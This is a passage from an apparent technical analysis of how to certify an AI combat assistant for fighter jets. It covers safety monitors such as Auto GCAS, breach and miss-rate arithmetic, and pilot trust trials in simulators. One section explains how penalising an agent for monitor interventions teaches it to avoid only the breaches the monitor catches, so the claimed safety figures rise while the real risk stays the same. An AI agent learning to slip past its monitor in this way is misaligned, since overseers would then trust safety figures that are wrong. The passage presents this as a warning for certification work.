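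The team finished the ground tests for Have Holidays and its sister campaign, Have Heat, within three months. None of Kohler, DefenseScoop or AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports the number of test points, how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft broke any limit.

### Ground-collision avoidance in service

ASTM's worked example of run-time assurance is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), in which the human pilot is the unproven component. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, takes control only if a collision is imminent, and returns control after the recovery. The technology moved from the F-16 to the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install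 Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's F-16s are also due to get it, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Popular Science describes two saves over Nevada in which pilots had passed out from high g-forces. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

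This record shows that an air force will let a program take control of a fighter from its pilot, and that doing so saves lives. The published figures count only saves, so they don't give a miss rate. Even 12 saves in 12 emergencies would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22 per cent. AFRL attributes three-quarters of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent all but 2 per cent of these deaths.

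### One breach in ten million hours

Suppose the missile-evasion agent would breach its height floor once in 1,000 flying hours, and the monitor misses one breach in 10,000. The two together then breach the floor at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is still ten times the British benchmark for catastrophic failures. Showing that the agent alone meets 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million hours without a breach. Testing the agent and the monitor separately appears to be far cheaper. For 95 per cent confidence in the combined figure, the team could run the agent for about 3,700 hours without a breach, and show the monitor about 37,000 breaches without a miss. (Each limit needs 97.5 per cent confidence, so the 3 in the usual formula becomes 3.7.)

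Multiplying the agent's breach rate by the monitor's miss rate is valid only if that miss rate holds for the breaches this particular agent produces. Measuring this directly would take longer than testing the agent and monitor together, because an agent that breaches its floor once in 1,000 hours would need 37 million hours to produce 37,000 breaches. The team therefore has to stage most of the breaches, and staged breaches may be easier to catch than real ones.

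Suppose the team stages steady dives, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them. It also misses one in ten dives in which the aircraft is rolling fast, but nobody has tested those. If only 1 per cent of the agent's breaches are rolling dives, the overall miss rate is about one in 900, and the combined rate is about 11 times what the team calculated.

The agent and the monitor may also fail for the same reason. If 1 per cent of breaches happen because a frozen sensor reports the wrong height, and the monitor uses the same sensor, the monitor will miss all of them. The combined rate can then be no better than 10⁻⁵ per hour. Auto GCAS has this kind of dependency, because it cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed, as a former F-16 instructor points out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). ASTM requires consistency checks on all data that reach the monitor,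 and suggests that designers can combine several monitors with different methods and inputs.

Retraining can also invalidate the miss rate in a way that looks like progress. If developers penalise the agent whenever the monitor intervenes, the agent would learn to avoid the breaches the monitor catches, but not those it misses. If the monitor had missed one of 10,000 breaches, training might remove 9,000 of those it caught. The agent would then breach its floor once in 10,000 hours, and an applicant who used the old miss rate would claim 10⁻⁸ uncaught breaches per hour. But the monitor would miss one in 1,000 of the remaining breaches, so the true rate would still be 10⁻⁷.

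The safest way to meet the condition is to show that the monitor catches every breach within its coverage, whatever the agent commands. ASTM's coverage rule suggests this approach, though it only classifies flight conditions as covered or uncovered and gives no miss rate. An applicant could support the argument by disconnecting the monitor in simulation, collecting every breach the agent commits, and replaying each one with the monitor connected. The applicant could also use the stress-testing programs applied to ACAS X to search for breaches the monitor misses, and could feed the monitor false sensor readings.

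For the height floor, a monitor verified in this way greatly reduces what simulation has to prove about the agent. Ordinary testing can demonstrate a breach rate of one in 1,000 hours. Simulation still has to show that the recovery works from every covered condition, but the team can check that against flight data and does not have to repeat this work after each retraining. An applicant should not assume the miss rate of existing systems. Using AFRL's one in 50 instead of one in 10,000 would give a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, though AFRL's estimate concerns crashes by human pilots and may not apply to an agent.

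### Interventions at the wrong moment

A monitor that acts early misses fewer breaches but interrupts more safe manoeuvres. An unnecessary pull-up is a nuisance in peacetime but could be fatal in combat. If the agent is diving behind a ridge to break a missile's lock, a monitor that pulls the aircraft up too soon exposes it to the missile again.

Suppose pilots meet one missile every 100 flying hours, the monitor wrongly interrupts one engagement in 100, and half of those interruptions lead to the loss of the aircraft. Wrong interruptions would then destroy one aircraft every 20,000 flying hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 500 times the rate of breaches in the calculation above. An applicant who reported only the breaches would leave out most of the risk the whole system creates.

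ASTM asks the designer to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but doesn't set one. Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary as a design requirement for Auto GCAS, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system. A combat assistant could have an override too, but a pilot who has handed over the controls may not notice the monitor's mistake in time. The team therefore has to run the agent and the monitor together in simulated engagements and count the aircraft lost because the monitor intervened. Those simulations need a threat model, so the monitor's tests depend partly on the intelligence that the height-floor claim does not need.

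### Bad advice within the limits

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can write down and measure in flight. In the example of the two seekers, the hard turn works less well against Seeker B than the dive behind a ridge. If both manoeuvres stay above the floor and within the load limits, the monitor never stops the agent from choosing the turn. The claims that the assistant defeats a missile or helps to win therefore need as much evidence with a monitor as without one.

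In the advisory mode the agent sends no commands to the controls, so the monitor has nothing to disconnect. It could check a recommended manoeuvre before the display shows it, but it would have to allow for the pilot's timing. In the 30-degree dive, starting the pull-up two seconds late loses another 250 metres of height, which raises the safe starting height from 340 metres above the floor to 590. Auto GCAS would still protect a pilot who followed bad advice and flew towards the ground, because it is designed with the pilot as the unproven component. Only the pilot can reject advice that is merely tactically poor.

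## Can pilots in simulators show how crews will use the assistant in combat?

An assistant that only advises can save or endanger an aircraft only through what the pilot does with its advice. Some of the evidence for the advisory mode must therefore come from pilots, and most of that evidence will come from pilots in simulators.

Pilots' behaviour can change the survival rate a great deal. Suppose the assistant's recommended manoeuvre saves the aircraft 80 per cent of the time, and the one pilots would choose themselves saves it 60 per cent of the time. If pilots take the advice in 70 per cent of engagements, chosen more or less at random, the survival rate is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60, or 74 per cent. An applicant who simulated the assistant without pilots would report 80 per cent. The rate will be higher than 74 per cent if pilots can tell good advice from bad, and lower if they follow the bad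 advice and reject the good.

### What pilot trials measure

The most important measurement is how often pilots accept the assistant's advice, recorded separately for good and bad advice. A pilot who follows all of it will score perfectly as long as the assistant is right, so researchers plant errors to see how often pilots accept bad advice. In a 1992 experiment with a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Seventy-five per cent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

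Some people who follow bad advice would have made the same mistake without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, separates these mistakes from the ones caused by the advice by having participants answer twice. They classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, then see a recommendation and answer again. A pilot with a missile approaching has no time to answer twice, so a test team would have to compare engagements flown with the assistant with similar ones flown without it.

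Researchers also time the decision, track where pilots look and measure workload, often with a NASA questionnaire on which pilots rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure. Questionnaires can also cover trust, but an authority should care more about what pilots do, because a pilot may express distrust of an assistant and still obey it when there is no time to think. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again* also gave behaviour more weight than feelings, in an experiment where four pilots with Mirage 2000 experience used an AI route planner on a simulated bombing mission.

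For the flying mode, the team has to measure how readily pilots hand over control and how quickly they take it back, both of which may depend on how much danger they face. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, German Air Force pilots tried an assistant for commanding drones that could offer a hint, simplify a task or take it over. They disliked heavy intervention when the threat was low. A trial with little threat could therefore underestimate how willing pilots would be to press the consent switch under attack.

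### The trust experiments of Air Combat Evolution

DARPA wanted pilots to manage the wider battle while an agent flew the dogfight, which works only if they can stop watching the agent for a while. Its L-29 flights at the University of Iowa measured whether they could. TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* explains that a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the agent's decisions. For the pilot being evaluated, it was much as if the agent were flying, so researchers could study trust in real flight before they had an aircraft that an agent could control.

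*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public description of such an experiment. Nine pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios, very probably in the L-29s. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disconnected the agent, how much they cross-checked its actions, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with conventional trust questionnaires and concluded that they could track signs of trust in real time.

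They had not yet sorted that trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, and certification depends on that distinction. An eye tracker can show that a pilot seldom checks the agent, but not whether the agent is reliable enough for that to be safe. To judge that, the team has to know how often the agent is wrong, and should preferably introduce errors deliberately.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, then tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other work. The pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres in which an agent was supposedly in control. With the system on, they performed the tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. Better performance at a lower workload is clearly good, but more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too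 little before.

In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School held an event DARPA called a Trust Capstone, which used simulators to gauge "pilot-agent alignment". DARPA planned to follow it with trust flights in the X-62A later that year. DARPA did not give the number of pilots in the simulators or their results, so an applicant could cite the event as a precedent for the method but not as evidence about pilots.

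All these experiments apply mainly to the flying mode, because the pilot's job was to monitor an agent and disconnect it if necessary. In the advisory mode, the pilot has to read a recommendation, judge it and fly it.

### Eight pilots and a deliberately faulty aid

A German experiment came closer to that situation. In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a thesis on commanding drones from a fighter cockpit, Dudek (2025) tested two decision aids on eight German Air Force fighter pilots in the fighter simulator at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. The pilots had between 102 and 2,100 hours in fighters.

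Every 20 seconds a new group of objects appeared on the map, and the pilot had to order a drone to attack the main target. The pilot chose the direction of attack and the type of fuse, trying to destroy every hostile object in the group without hitting a neutral one. In one mission the aid proposed a setting, which the pilot could change. In the other, the pilot chose a setting first, and the aid criticised that choice if it calculated a better one. Dudek made the aid give wrong advice on 4 of the 24 groups in each mission.

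In each mission, four of the groups had no correct solution. The results for the other 20, added up over the eight pilots, were:

| | Aid that proposes | Aid that criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to set up an attack | 6.3 s | 10.6 s |
| Main targets attacked | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Wrong orders when the aid was right | 3 of 136 | 2 of 136 |
| Wrong orders when the aid was wrong | 1 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

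Dudek had expected pilots to catch more errors with the critic, since they had to think for themselves first, but all three wrong orders given on the critic's faulty advice came from pilots who accepted it blindly. The single error with the faulty proposing aid came from a pilot who changed the setting and misjudged the effect. The numbers are too small to rank the two aids. Even if the trials were independent, zero blind acceptances in 24 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to 12 per cent, and three in 24 with a rate of up to 29 per cent.

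The pilots also used the critic in a way its designer had not intended. Eight times, they deliberately submitted a bad setting so that the critic would supply a better one. In one of these cases, the critic's answer was wrong and the pilot sent it anyway. After one training session and part of a mission, pilots had begun to rely on the critic in place of their own judgement, which it was meant to check.

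Dudek suggests that an assistant should criticise the user's choice when decisions are rare and important, and propose a choice when they are frequent and minor. Evading a missile is rare and important, but a pilot who has only a few seconds cannot choose a manoeuvre, wait for criticism and choose again. The assistant therefore has to propose a manoeuvre, and the pilot has to spot a bad one at a glance.

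Pilots may find it much harder to resist bad advice in combat than they did in Munich. The simulator there drew the expected damage on the map, so pilots could see whether a setting would hit a neutral object, and Dudek thinks this probably helped them resist bad advice. No display can show as reliably whether a turn will defeat a missile whose seeker nobody has examined. The Munich pilots also didn't have to fly, because their jet circled automatically throughout.

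### What a simulator leaves out

Banger fought Falco in the AlphaDogfight Trials from a chair, so he felt none of the g-forces of real turns. At 6 g, a head and helmet that together weigh 7 kilograms load the neck as if they weighed 42 kilograms. Blood drains from the head, vision narrows, and the pilot has to tense the legs and abdomen to stay conscious. If a second missile appears during such a turn, the pilot must read the assistant's new recommendation in that condition.

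The Munich simulator did not move either. Dudek warns that the forces and vibration of a real fighter could seriously disturb how pilots use the controls and displays. The simulator also left out the radio traffic between members of a formation, which in combat may compete with the assistant's spoken warnings.

Fear, fatigue and real consequences are harder to reproduce in a simulator. A pilot who follows bad advice there loses only a simulated aircraft. A pilot six hours into a combat mission, with a real missile approaching, may follow the display without checking it, or may ignore it and fall back on a drilled manoeuvre. Simulator results could therefore overstate or understate how much crews will rely on the assistant, so an applicant cannot correct them by adding a safety margin.

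Simulators can also lead pilots to trust an assistant more than they should. After losing to Falco for ten minutes, Banger told Aviation Week that he trusted the AI's fine control of the aircraft. But Falco always had his exact position. A squadron that practises with an assistant fed perfect simulated data could come to trust it just as much, and still do so in an aircraft whose sensors are sometimes wrong.

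To measure the difference, a test team could give the same pilots the same recommendations in a simulator and in an aircraft. If a pilot starts to respond after 2 seconds in the simulator and 2.6 in flight, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second descends about 75 metres during the extra 0.6 seconds. Testing a dozen pilots this way would show how much the delay varies from person to person, and the applicant could add the flight delays to the simulated engagements. DARPA's plan for a simulator event followed by X-62A flights could have allowed this comparison if the same pilots took part in both. Even then, it would capture the effects of g and motion, but not the fear of a real missile.

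### Reliance that takes months to build

Reliance on an assistant also grows with use. The Munich pilots had a 25-minute training mission in which neither aid made a mistake. Dudek had told them beforehand that both aids could fail and that the responsibility was theirs. They then met an error about once every six targets, often enough to give them reason for suspicion, but still rated both aids as fairly reliable.

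A squadron pilot might see 500 good recommendations over a year of training before receiving a dangerous one. An afternoon's trial in Munich cannot establish how carefully that pilot would check the 501st. A more realistic trial would make errors rarer, but it would need much more simulator time. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a team needs 5,900 engagements to observe how pilots respond to 59 errors. At five minutes each, that is about 490 hours in the simulator.

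An air force could spread the work over several months by installing the assistant in its ordinary training simulators, recording how pilots use it and occasionally planting an error. Pilots would come to rely on the assistant as they would in service. Instructors would have to explain each planted error soon afterwards so that nobody learned a bad manoeuvre from it, but the rest of the squadron would then hear about the errors.

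### Fifty-nine trials

To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots follow a dangerous recommendation less than 5 per cent of the time, an applicant needs 59 independent trials in which no pilot follows it, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a pilot follows it in one trial, the applicant needs 93 trials in total.

Sixty trials from six pilots, each flying ten, can be much weaker evidence than one trial from each of 59 pilots. Suppose one pilot in ten always obeys the display and the others never accept dangerous advice. Pilots then accept dangerous advice 10 per cent of the time on average, twice the permitted figure. A sample of 59 pilots would include no obedient pilots only 0.2 per cent of the time, but a sample of six would include none 53 per cent of the time. More trials with the same six would not change this, because they give no information about the other pilots. If all six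 have clean records, the results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a share of obedient pilots above about 39 per cent.

Real pilots are less extreme, so repeated trials do add something. Statisticians describe the similarity between two trials by the same pilot with a correlation ρ, and estimate that N trials, with m from each pilot, are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the simulator experiment described in PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, 13 experienced fighter pilots each made 24 observations of drones, some of them faulty, which gives 312 in all. If ρ were 0.2, these would be worth about 56 independent trials. Doubling the number of observations per pilot would raise that only to 60, whereas doubling the number of pilots would raise it to 111.

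Pilots' behavior also changes during a trial. In another of Dudek's experiments, the same eight pilots had orders not to attack one type of vehicle. They attacked 6 of 48 such vehicles in their first mission and, after a reminder of the rules, 12 of 528 in the remaining 11 missions. A planted error has a similar effect, because a pilot who has just caught one will check the next recommendation more carefully. The first dangerous recommendation each pilot receives is therefore the most informative, and a team that counted only those would need 59 pilots.

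Such a result would reduce the simulated testing the agent needs. If pilots met one missile every 100 flying hours and followed dangerous advice no more than 5 per cent of the time, the agent could give such advice once in 50,000 engagements and still meet the British benchmark of 10⁻⁸ per flying hour. Without the pilot's judgement, the limit would be one in a million. For 95 per cent confidence in the combined figure, the team would need 72 trials in which pilots rejected dangerous advice, plus about 185,000 simulated engagements in which the agent gave none. Without the pilot trials, it would need three million simulated engagements.

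As with a monitor's miss rate, the 5 per cent holds only for errors like the ones the team planted. Pilots will easily reject a recommendation to dive at a hillside. An agent trained against the wrong seeker model would recommend a hard turn with flares, which is harder to reject because it looks like what their instructors taught them.
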